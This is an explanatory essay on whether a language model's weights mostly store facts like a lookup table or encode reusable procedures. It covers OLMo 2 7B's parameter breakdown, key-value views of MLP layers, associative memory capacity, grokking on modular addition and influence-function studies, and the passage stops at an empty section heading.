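# How Much of a Language Model Is Lookup Table and How Much Is Algorithm

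## What the question asks: tables, algorithms and parameters

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It learns its behaviour through training rather than having it written by hand. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text. These numbers then stay fixed while people use the model.

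Some of what a model does looks like retrieval. If it continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the pairing must be stored somewhere in the weights, because no one could work out the answer from the word "France". Other behaviour looks more like calculation, as when a model adds two long numbers that never appeared together in its training text. Researchers disagree about how much of a model is devoted to each, partly because they use the words "table", "algorithm" and "share" loosely.

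### The weights and where they sit

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of many similar blocks. OLMo 2 7B is a good example to study because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released the training data and code along with the weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture, and the configuration file on Hugging Face, *OLMo-2-1124-7B / config.json*, lists the exact dimensions.

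A token enters the model as a whole number between 0 and 100,351. The input embedding matrix has one row for each number, and the matching row, a list of 4,096 values, becomes the starting vector at that position in the text. The vector then goes through 32 blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP layer (also called the feed-forward layer), which processes each position on its own. Each layer adds its output to the vector. After the last block, the model compares the vector with each row of an output embedding matrix, which has one row per token, and the 100,352 results become the scores for the next token.

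An attention layer in this model consists of four square matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions matter to the current one, and the value and output matrices determine what information moves from those positions to the current one. The MLP layer has three matrices, usually called gate, up and down (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*). The gate and up matrices each turn the layer's 4,096 input values into 11,008. The layer applies a fixed nonlinear function to the gate's values, multiplies each result by the corresponding value from the up matrix, and uses the down matrix to turn the 11,008 products back into 4,096 values. Each of the 11,008 hidden units is a neuron, with two vectors of input weights and one of output weights, or 12,288 weights in all.

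The parameter count is then a matter of multiplication.

| Part of OLMo 2 7B | Calculation | Weights | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 32 × 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 | 4,328,521,728 | 59.3% |
| Attention layers | 32 × 4 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 2,147,483,648 | 29.4% |
| Input and output embeddings | 2 × 100,352 × 4,096 | 822,083,584 | 11.3% |
| Normalization | 32 × 4 × 4,096 + 4,096 | 528,384 | under 0.01% |
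| Total | | 7,298,617,344 | 100% |

The last small item is the scaling factors that keep the vectors at a steady size. According to Hugging Face's documentation page, *OLMo2*, they act on the queries and keys and on the output of each layer. The total matches the size of the downloadable files. The six weight files on Ai2's model page, *OLMo-2-1124-7B*, add up to 29.19 gigabytes, or 7.30 billion weights at four bytes each.

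Excluding embeddings, the MLP layers hold 66.8% of the model's parameters. This is close to the two-thirds that *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives for a typical transformer. The paper proposes that these layers work as key-value memories. How much of the model is lookup table therefore depends largely on what the MLP layers do. We can't determine a weight's function from its location alone, so we need a way to tell a table from an algorithm.

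### Telling a table from an algorithm

A lookup table stores input-output pairs, each independent of the others. An algorithm is a procedure of fixed length that gives correct outputs for many inputs, including inputs nobody has tried before. Three tests distinguish them: whether the description gets longer as it covers more inputs, whether someone can change one answer without changing the others, and whether it handles inputs that nobody put in.

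The crude way to add two numbers between 00 and 99 is to look up the answer in a table with a row for every ordered pair, which takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 rows. The row for 47 and 38 contains 85. The school method adds column by column from the right. It stores only a row for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1, which takes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 rows, and each row gives a digit to write down and a carry to pass on. For 47 + 38, the row for 7, 8 and no carry gives a digit of 5 and a carry of 1. The row for 4, 3 and a carry of 1 then gives a digit of 8 and a carry of 0, so the answer is again 85.

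The two methods agree on all 10,000 sums and come apart on every test. Three-digit numbers push the big table to a million rows, and each further digit multiplies it by a hundred, while the carry rule gets by with the same 200 rows and the instruction to keep moving left. If someone changes the big table's row for 47 + 38 to 86, one sum goes wrong. If someone changes the carry rule's row for 7, 8 and no carry, so that it gives 6 where it gave 5, then 155 sums go wrong: the 100 that have 7 and 8 in the units column, and another 55 that have them in the tens column with no carry coming in. As for unseen inputs, a big table without a row for 47 + 38 simply has no answer, whereas the carry rule will add two fifty-digit numbers that nobody has ever added. (How language models themselves add is another matter, and a messier one.)

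The carry rule's 200 rows are themselves a lookup table. The table grows with the number base (base 16 needs 512 rows), and a missing row can't be worked out from the others. So an algorithm can contain a table, and whether one sees a table or an algorithm depends on the level of detail one looks at.

People have built machines on this plan. The IBM 1620, a scientific computer, added and multiplied by looking up digits in core storage, and it could work on numbers of any length that fit there (IBM, 1965). *Data Flow and Field Length Definition*, a page of the IBM manual, places the addition table at positions 00300 through 00399 and explains that a flag on a stored digit stands for a carry. A hundred positions were enough because two digits alone picked out the entry, so the machine had to bring in the incoming carry by other means. IBM also warns programmers not to alter the table, since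 the arithmetic could then come out wrong. This is an example of the second test, because changing one entry can spoil many sums.

OLMo 2 7B also contains a lookup table by design, the input embedding. Adding a token to the vocabulary requires a new row, changing one row leaves the others unchanged, and a token ID without a row has no vector. The table has 411 million weights, or 5.6% of the model. The dispute is about the remaining weights, where the designers specified no such table but training may have produced one.

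The rest can always be described as a table. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind points out that, on any finite set of inputs, each neuron amounts to a list of its values on those inputs, and the network's output to a sum of such lists. In their made-up example, a neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on down the list of athletes. A network that has learned a general rule can be described this way just as well. The important question is whether a much shorter description gives the same outputs, which is why the first test matters most.

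The model's weights are a shorter description of its behavior than a full lookup table would be. OLMo 2 7B accepts up to 4,096 tokens, and a full table of inputs of that length would need about 10 to the power 20,486 rows. The weights also can't hold a complete copy of the training text. Walsh and colleagues report 22.38 trillion bytes of text for the main stage of training, which is about 770 times the size of the weight files and far more than lossless compression could fit in them. The more modest claim worth debating is that most of the weights hold particular entries (names, dates, set phrases, who founded what) and that a fairly small shared procedure is used to look them up.

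### Mixed cases, and overlapping ones

It helps to distinguish a task from the mechanism that performs it. Google DeepMind calls a task pure memorisation if earlier examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't tell anyone which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. At the other end are tasks where a rule learned from examples applies to new cases. English plurals fall in between because adding "s" usually works, but speakers have to remember exceptions such as "children".

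Much of language, like the plurals, falls between lookup table and algorithm. Merullo and colleagues place the fact about Paris there too, because it is a specific piece of information that stays the same however it is worded. To answer both "Which city is France's capital?" and "Paris is the capital of what country?", a model needs more than a stored sentence, because it must have some general way to recognise that both questions refer to the same entry. The table entry is useless without a procedure to reach it, which reverses the dependence in the carry rule.

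*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) examines whether one set of weights can both memorize facts and apply a rule when no designer divides the weights between the two jobs. It uses a case simple enough to analyze mathematically. Each training example is a random vector with a label of plus or minus one. A fixed rule sets the label for most examples, and a coin flip sets it for the rest. The learner is not told which examples are which. It is then tested on the coin-flip labels it saw and, separately, on applying the rule to new vectors.

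The simplest learner, a linear classifier, can't both recall the random labels and apply the rule well. Farné and colleagues varied the penalty on large weights, and no setting gave reasonably low error on both tasks. Learners equivalent to a network of unlimited width did better. With a tenth of the labels random, one of them recalled nearly all the random labels and still applied the rule well, though a similar learner with a different nonlinear function did not. Spare capacity therefore helps, but the form of the network matters too. The setting is far from language, so we can't infer from it how a language model splits its weights. But it does show that a network can learn both facts and rules from training data that doesn't mark which examples are which.

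Superposition makes it harder to tell which parameters store which entries. The IBM 1620 held its addition table in a hundred identifiable positions, but a trained network need not keep its entries at separate addresses. A vector of two numbers has room for two perpendicular directions, but it can also hold three directions 120 degrees apart, one for each of three items. If one item is present, the unit that measures along its direction reads 1 and the other two read −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. Three items can therefore share two dimensions without loss, provided only one is present at a time. When two are present, each gives a weaker signal of 0.5.

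Randomly chosen directions overlap less in larger vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by only about 1/64, so a layer can store far more than 4,096 features or associations with only a little noise. To the extent that a language model does this, each weight takes part in many associations and each association is spread over many weights. It may then be impossible to sort the weights into those that store facts and those that carry out procedures, even though the model has plenty of both.

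### Three meanings of "share"

Even if the sorting were possible, the question "How much of the model is lookup table?" would still have at least three answers, which can differ greatly.

A small network of a million weights could both add numbers and give the randomly assigned four-digit telephone extension of any of an office's 10,000 employees. If training built a wasteful adder out of 600,000 weights and put the extension directory in the other 400,000, the directory's share of the network, counted by weights, would be 40%.

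The directory accounts for about 99% of the stored information. A random four-digit number takes 13.3 bits to record, so the directory's 10,000 numbers take roughly 133,000 bits. The adder has many weights but stores far less information. Its carry table has 200 rows with twenty possible values each, which take at most 865 bits, and the instructions for using the table add a few hundred more.

A third measure is the share of behaviour that each part accounts for. If 95 of every 100 questions that reach the network are sums, deleting the whole directory would spoil only 5% of the answers. This share depends on the questions as much as on the network, so it would change if people started asking for more extensions. The shares needn't add up to 100%, since "What is Ann's extension plus 12?" requires both parts. The effect of removing part of a language model also depends on what is asked. When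 Merullo and colleagues removed part of the content of OLMo 2 7B's MLP weights, the model got worse at recalling facts from memory but largely kept its accuracy on factual questions where the prompt supplied the relevant text.

So 40%, 99% and 5% are all correct answers about the same directory. Measuring how many random facts a network can absorb gives evidence about stored information, while deleting weights and seeing what breaks gives evidence about behaviour. Getting a share of the weights from either experiment requires assumptions about how densely the weights are packed and how much they overlap, and much of the dispute is over those assumptions.

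One view is that most of the weights store associations, chiefly in the MLP layers, and that the procedures that use them take up little room. The opposing view is that training mostly produces computation shared by many inputs, and that particular facts make up a modest remainder. Other researchers think the weights can't be divided this way because the same weights do both jobs. If they are right, one could still measure how much of the information or behaviour is due to lookup, but the share of the weights would have no definite value.

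## The view that most parameters store associations

The case for a large store with a small computing core begins with the space each needs. The rule for carrying digits in addition takes the same space no matter how many sums it is used for, but every extra fact takes extra space. Internet text is full of names, dates, titles and stock phrases, and each one that a model stores makes some later token a little easier to predict. On this view, training therefore fills most of the weights with such associations.

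### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, described a version of this view in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict internet text, does two unrelated things. It gives the model knowledge, and it makes the model intelligent by forming "all these little circuits and algorithms". Karpathy wants to remove much of the knowledge and keep the rest of the model, which he calls the cognitive core. He would leave in some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't think in its head. He said internet text is so poor that only very large models can compress it, and "most of that compression is memory work instead of cognitive work". He guessed that a core of a billion parameters could one day hold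 a productive conversation and look up the facts it lacked, whereas leading models have about a trillion parameters.

A billion is 0.1% of a trillion, but that ratio doesn't estimate how much of a present model does the computing. Karpathy's core would learn from much cleaner data, probably by imitating a better model, while a present model may run the same procedures wastefully, like the adder that took up 600,000 weights. The billion is also a guess. When Patel suggested that the core might be far smaller, Karpathy replied that it should take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting". The main objection to the idea, from the software blogger Sean Goedecke, is that reasoning may itself need a lot of background knowledge. In that case no one could remove the knowledge and keep the reasoning.

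Tests of factual recall fit the idea that facts and procedures draw on different resources. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 models on 1,400 questions that reasoning can't answer, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. The models had between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit). Newer models showed no measurable gain over older ones of the same size, although small new models soon match large old ones on ordinary benchmarks. In mixtures of experts, which have many alternative MLP blocks and use only a few of them for each token, recall followed the total number of parameters (R² = 0.67) more closely than the number in use at once (0.41), as one would expect if the idle blocks hold facts too.

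*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) also provides evidence for this view. A looped model sends its vectors through the same layers several times, so it does more computation with the same weights. Looping improved performance, but the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter whether they made one pass or four.

These results show that storing facts requires weights and that procedures can improve without additional weights. They don't show that facts take up most of the weights, because recall would follow model size just as closely if facts filled a tenth of every model. The argument that facts take up most of the weights is based on the MLP layers, which hold two-thirds of the weights outside the embeddings and have a formula similar to that of a memory.

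### An MLP layer as keys and values

The formula is easiest to see in the older kind of MLP layer, which has two matrices. The first has a row kᵢ for each neuron, and the second has a row vᵢ for each neuron. When a vector x arrives, the layer takes the dot product kᵢ · x for every neuron by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The more x points in the direction of kᵢ, the larger this number is. The layer then applies a nonlinear function f, which in the simplest case turns negative numbers into zero. This leaves one coefficient per neuron. Multiplying the list of coefficients by the second matrix adds up that matrix's rows, each weighted by its coefficient:

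MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

So the layer compares its input with a set of keys and returns a weighted sum of the matching values, which is the definition of a key-value memory. Geva and colleagues point out that an earlier network designed as a memory uses the same formula, except that it scales its coefficients to add up to one. For a neuron in OLMo 2 7B with gate and up vectors gᵢ and uᵢ, the coefficient becomes f(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x), and the rest of the formula stays the same.

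A layer of this form can be a literal lookup table. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2025) set the weights of one by hand, with one neuron for each token in the vocabulary. The neuron's key is the token's embedding, and its value contains the log probability of every possible next token. If the embeddings are nearly perpendicular, only the neuron for the current token responds. After "neural", for example, that neuron would lower the scores of nearly all tokens except likely ones such as "network". Adding a token to the vocabulary requires adding a neuron, and changing one neuron's value changes only the predictions that follow its token.

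### What researchers found in trained neurons

Geva and colleagues looked for something similar in a model that had learned its own weights. They used a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, which other researchers had trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They randomly picked ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, 160 in all. For each neuron, they ran every prefix of every training sentence through the model ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 that gave the largest coefficients. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They called a pattern shallow if the prefixes shared words and semantic if they shared a topic.

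The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns became more common from layer 10 upward, where one neuron responded to passages about television shows and another to text that stopped partway through a range of times. In a larger sample of 1,600 neurons, deleting the last word affected the upper layers less than the lower ones, which supports the students' labels.

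The match between keys and values was much weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the output embedding matrix to find its highest-scoring token, then checked whether that token came next in the text that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. The rate rose to only 3.5% in the upper layers, though that is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%. Some of the matches do look like table entries. For example, one neuron's highest-scoring token was "part", which was the next token in 92% of the neuron's 50 strongest examples, including a sentence containing "owing in large part".

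Single neurons seldom determined what a layer predicted. On 4,000 passages from outside the training data, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any neuron in it. When a neuron's top token matched the layer's, it was usually a very common word such as "the" or "of". Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may store very common patterns on their own, while other predictions require combining many neurons.

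So a neuron in this model rarely gives an answer by itself, as an entry in a lookup table would. Many of the keys are also too general to be entries, since "text that breaks off inside a range of times" covers countless sentences that weren't in the training data. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) describes how later researchers went from these patterns to the bolder claim that keys and values store facts, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada, but the patterns alone don't support that claim.

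Neurons with clear patterns are also harder to find in newer models. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, sampled 50 neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Their one annotator saw no clear pattern in 36. Geva and colleagues had used a different standard, counting a pattern if it appeared in three of 25 texts. In an automatic test, a language model described what activated each neuron, then used its description to predict the neuron's activity on new text. Gemma's neurons scored 0.71 on average, while those of an untrained network with random weights scored 0.68. Being able to describe what activates a neuron is therefore weak evidence that training stored something there.

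### Many associations in one matrix

A layer that combines hundreds of neurons can still work as a table if each entry extends over many of them. The simplest table of this kind is the linear associative memory, which adds all its key-value pairs together in one matrix:

W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Each term vᵢkᵢᵀ is a whole matrix, whose entry in row r and column c is the r-th number of the value times the c-th number of the key. To look up the value for a key kⱼ, one multiplies W by it:

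Wkⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · kⱼ) = vⱼ(kⱼ · kⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ vᵢ(kᵢ · kⱼ)

If every key has length 1, the first term is exactly the value that belongs to kⱼ. The second term is cross-talk, the sum of all the other values, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with kⱼ.

Suppose W stores two facts, that the capital of France is Paris and that the capital of Italy is Rome. Let the key for France be (1, 0) and the key for Italy (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. Let the value for Paris be (1, 0) and the value for Rome (0, 1). Then W has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying W by the key for France gives (1, 0.6), a score of 1 for Paris and 0.6 for Rome. Multiplying it by the key for Italy gives 0.6 for Paris and 1 for Rome. The cross-talk is large, but the correct capital scores higher in both cases.

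If we now add the Italian region of Lazio, whose capital is also Rome, with the key (0.6, −0.8), the second row of W becomes (1.2, 0). The key for France then gives 1 for Paris and 1.2 for Rome, so the memory returns the wrong capital for France even though we didn't change that entry. Entries in such a table are independent only to the extent that their keys don't overlap, so editing one fact can change the answer for another.

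Larger matrices do far better. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically overlap by about 1/64, so each unrelated entry changes a wrong answer's score by about 1/64 × 1/64 = 1/4,096. These changes are as often negative as positive, so 100,000 of them add up to only about √100,000 / 4,096, or 0.08, while the right answer scores 1. Looking up all 100,000 entries produces about ten billion wrong scores, and even the highest should reach only about half the right one. The matrix has 16.8 million weights, or 168 per entry. At that density, the MLP layers of OLMo 2 7B could hold about 26 million associations, compared with 352,256 if each neuron held one.

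In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved formal versions of this kind of estimate. They showed that a linear memory with random keys and values can hold a number of associations roughly proportional to its number of weights, provided no two keys share a value. An MLP can also hold this many. The relationship is only roughly proportional because the weights needed per association grow with the logarithm of the number of associations. A d × d matrix could hold only d associations if the keys had to be perpendicular, so the overlap that causes cross-talk also makes the large capacity possible. Nichani and colleagues also proved that any method needs at least N log₂ M bits to store N independent choices among M possible answers, so no method could improve on their memories by more than logarithmic factors.

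They then gave a one-layer transformer the task of finding a subject and a relation among filler tokens and supplying the answer. It could recall all the facts if either its MLP layer or its attention layer was large enough to store them. In their experiments, extra attention weights made up for having fewer MLP weights. A large store of facts therefore need not be in the MLP layers, even though those layers have the most room.

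The nonlinear step in an MLP reduces the cross-talk. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) constructs the weights of a fact-storing MLP without training. Two random matrices each turn the key into a longer list of numbers, and the layer multiplies the two lists entry by entry. An output matrix then stores the values against these products, just as W stores them against the keys. This replaces the overlap between two keys with approximately its square. In the example with three facts, each overlap of 0.6 with France becomes 0.36, so Rome's score falls from 1.2 to 0.72 and Paris again has the highest score.

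The number of weights this design needs grows with the number of facts at the slowest rate the theory allows. Nichani and colleagues' construction needed between 10 and 104 times as many weights as the best version by Garcia and colleagues to store the same facts. Ordinary training needed only one-sixth to one-tenth as many weights as that best version. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026), one-layer transformers trained on a recall task with short inputs also came close to the theoretical capacity.

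A stored fact is useful only if the rest of the model can retrieve it. In a transformer, the attention layer gives the MLP only an approximate key, mixed with traces of other tokens. When Garcia and colleagues put a fact-storing MLP into a small transformer, the model could retrieve only facts whose right answer scored clearly higher than the others. Their estimates also get worse when keys or values are close together, as the vectors in real language models are, so 26 million is an optimistic figure for OLMo.

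This theory removes one possible objection to the storage view, because MLP layers clearly have room for an enormous table and training can fill it. But the networks in these experiments had almost nothing to learn except facts, so we can infer little from the results about how training divides the weights when a network also has to learn grammar, arithmetic and reasoning.

### Why the form alone proves little

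MLP layers have the form of a key-value memory whatever they compute, so that form does not show that they work as lookup tables.

A layer with three neurons can find the larger of two numbers a and b. If f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone, then

max(a, b) = f(a − b) + f(b) − f(−b)

In key-value terms, the keys are (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the values are 1, 1 and −1. For 7 and 3 the layer gives 4 + 3 − 0 = 7, and for 3 and 7 it gives 0 + 7 − 0 = 7. These three "memories" give the right answer for every pair of numbers. Changing the first value from 1 to 2 makes the answer wrong for every pair in which a is larger. By the tests for telling a table from an algorithm, this is an algorithm. Researchers who study arithmetic in language models also use the key-value formula, as in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), because it applies both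 to neurons that help with a calculation and to neurons that store a name.

Garcia and colleagues prove more generally that if you record an MLP's outputs for enough varied inputs, the MLP is exactly equal to an associative memory of those input-output pairs, once you correct for the overlaps between them. They use the theorem to design better memories, but the proof works for any sufficiently varied inputs, whether or not the network saw them in training. For instance, the layer that computes the larger of two numbers follows a general rule, but it is also exactly equal to a memory of three examples: 7 and 3, 3 and 7, and −5 and −2. Given 10 and 4, this memory returns 1.5 times the first stored answer minus a fourteenth of the second. Both answers are 7, so the result is 10.5 − 0.5 = 10.

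Training history doesn't help distinguish lookup from algorithm either. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews a proof that any linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard method, equals its starting weights plus a memory of its training inputs. The keys are the inputs, and the values are the corrections that training made in response to them. This holds whether the layer learned to add or learned telephone extensions.

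Evidence that an MLP layer acts as a lookup table has to come from how the layer behaves. *More Than Memory* (Yang, 2026) tested this in four models by turning the output of one MLP layer at a time up or down on tasks that required finding an answer in a long prompt. Yang argues that if MLP layers only supplied stored information, turning one down should mostly hurt performance. But removing the last MLP layer's output improved performance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, and doubling it reduced performance. About 60% of layers also changed roles depending on whether the question used the same words as the passage containing the answer.

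Yang concludes that an MLP layer is not a "side table", because its output goes straight into the vector that later layers read. This makes it harder to move the stored facts out cleanly, which matters for designs such as DeepSeek's Engram, which adds a separate lookup table. It is weaker evidence against the view that MLP layers store associations. The answer was in the prompt in these tests, so a layer that stores associations from training could easily do harm by favouring a familiar continuation over the one in the text. Different questions would also match different keys in a layer, which might explain why layers changed roles.

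## The view that most of what a model learns is reusable computation

If a model responds sensibly to far more inputs than its weights could list, some of what it learned must apply to many different inputs. Supporters of this view think most of what a model learns is reusable in this way.

### More inputs than a table could list

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by lookup alone. Its makers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies make sense. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. Block argued that this machine could pass for a person yet has "the intelligence of a toaster", so sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence.

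Block also considered the objection that the list would be impossibly long. With 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings to sort through, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that his argument only required the machine to be logically possible. That reply doesn't defend the view that a real language model works this way, since a real model has to fit on a computer.

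The computer scientist Drew McDermott arrived at a much larger number in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He limited each message to 85 words, nearly all of them from a list of 10,000 common ones, and still counted about 10^367 possible messages. A table covering fifty exchanges would have more than 10^17,000 entries.

McDermott also showed how to shrink such a table. Suppose someone types "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine for the name. The table needs a separate set of continuations for Pradeep, Michio, and every other name. A program that saves the name and copies it out when needed can use the same continuations for everyone. Shrinking the table this way is ordinary programming, and it starts to replace the table with an algorithm.

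The same problem arises with much shorter inputs. The 100,352 tokens in OLMo 2 7B's vocabulary can form 100,352⁵, or about 10²⁵, different five-token contexts. A token takes up at least one byte, so the 22.38 trillion bytes of text in the main stage of its training can't contain more than 22.38 trillion of these contexts, or about one in 450 billion. Most possible contexts are gibberish, but even if only one in a billion made sense, there would be about 450 times as many sensible contexts as the text could contain.

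The weights also cannot hold all the text that did appear in training. At about 2 bits per parameter, the figure from the looped models, they have room for 14.6 billion bits. A good compressor might shrink the training text to a tenth of its size, but the result would still be about 18 trillion bits, more than a thousand times what the weights can hold.

This rules out a table of every context, but not a table of selected entries with a simple rule for contexts that are missing. A program could store common short phrases and, given a new context, drop words from the beginning until the rest matched an entry. It would always produce some answer, though often a poor one. So the size argument shows that a model must compress its training text and generalize somehow. Researchers have to look at what networks learn to find out whether training produces anything better than this fallback rule.

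### A network that replaced its table

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which goes once round the clock and ends at 37. A complete table of answers has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, with one block and 512 neurons in its MLP layer, on 30% of these entries (about 3,830) and tested it on the other 8,939.

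The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. A table of the training pairs has no entries for unseen pairs, so by then the network must have been doing something other than looking up answers.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure from the weights. The embedding turns each number a into a position on a circle, given by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the positions of a and b, using the standard identities

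cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This amounts to adding two angles, and a full turn round the circle takes care of the remainder. Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With only one circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. For 100 + 50 with k = 14, the right answer, 37, scores 1, and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores 1.4.

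To see when the network switched to this procedure, Nanda and colleagues measured its loss, or how wrong its predictions are, with the five frequencies removed from its output and again with only those five kept. Removing five frequencies should ruin the trigonometric procedure but do little harm to a memorized table, which is spread over all the frequencies.

| Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on unseen pairs | Training loss without the five frequencies | Loss with only the five frequencies |
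|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | low | high | rises | starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

In the first period, the network memorized the training pairs. In the second, it learned the procedure and began to rely on it even for pairs it had memorized, but its answers to unseen pairs were still poor. Those answers improved only in the third period, when the network lost most of what it had memorized. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the finished network reduced its loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the directions in the MLP's output that carry those frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing.

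The network switched from memorizing to the general rule only when something in training discouraged large weights. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Memorizing more pairs takes more total weight, while the trigonometric procedure takes the same amount for any number of pairs. With enough training pairs, the network learned the rule without a separate period of memorizing. This may be closer to a language model's situation, since a language model sees most of its training text only once or a few times.

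Networks don't always learn the same procedure for modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which different training settings led to different mechanisms. Computation can also be hard to recognize. When researchers applied the same frequency analysis to multiplication modulo a prime, they found a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this mixture to the choice of analysis and shows that the network turns multiplication into addition.

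The trick is easiest to follow modulo 7, where every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵. Both 3⁵ and 12 leave remainder 5 when divided by 7. Because the network can multiply by adding exponents, it needs a table of six exponents instead of 36 products. Weights that seem to have no pattern may therefore hold an algorithm that nobody has yet looked at in the right way, so a lack of visible structure is poor evidence for a lookup table.

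### The training documents behind an answer

Nobody has analyzed a full-sized language model this thoroughly, but researchers can study which training documents its answers depend on. If the model looks up answers, each one should depend on the few documents that contain it, whereas if it applies a procedure, documents that demonstrate the procedure should affect its answers to all questions of that type.

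Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 that required simple mathematics, such as two-step arithmetic or finding the slope of a line through two points. They then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer. Retraining the model without each document in turn would have been far too expensive, so they estimated influence with the formula

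influence of document x = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) gives the direction in which the loss on document x rises fastest, so extra training on x pushes the weights the opposite way. The matrix H describes how strongly the rest of the training data holds the weights in place, and multiplying by its inverse turns the push into an estimate of how far the weights would move. The gradient ∇f then converts that movement into a change in f, the log probability the model gives the answer.

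Ruis and colleagues found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure (one asked when the Beinecke Library opened). For the mathematical questions, they found the answer there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Documents further down the ranking contained answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

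The documents that mattered for mathematics often showed how to solve the problem. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included code or a formula for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the questions used different numbers. This was mostly not true of factual questions.

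Ruis and colleagues looked at only 2.5 billion tokens of training text, so the most influential documents for mathematics may have been rare ones outside their sample. They think this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so clearly relevant. They also tried questions that resembled the mathematical ones on the surface but required no reasoning, and the overlap mostly disappeared. In the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents carried a somewhat bigger share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts. This fits their account less well, because a general procedure might be expected to draw on more documents. They suggest as an explanation that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it.

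### Reasoning about invented people and places

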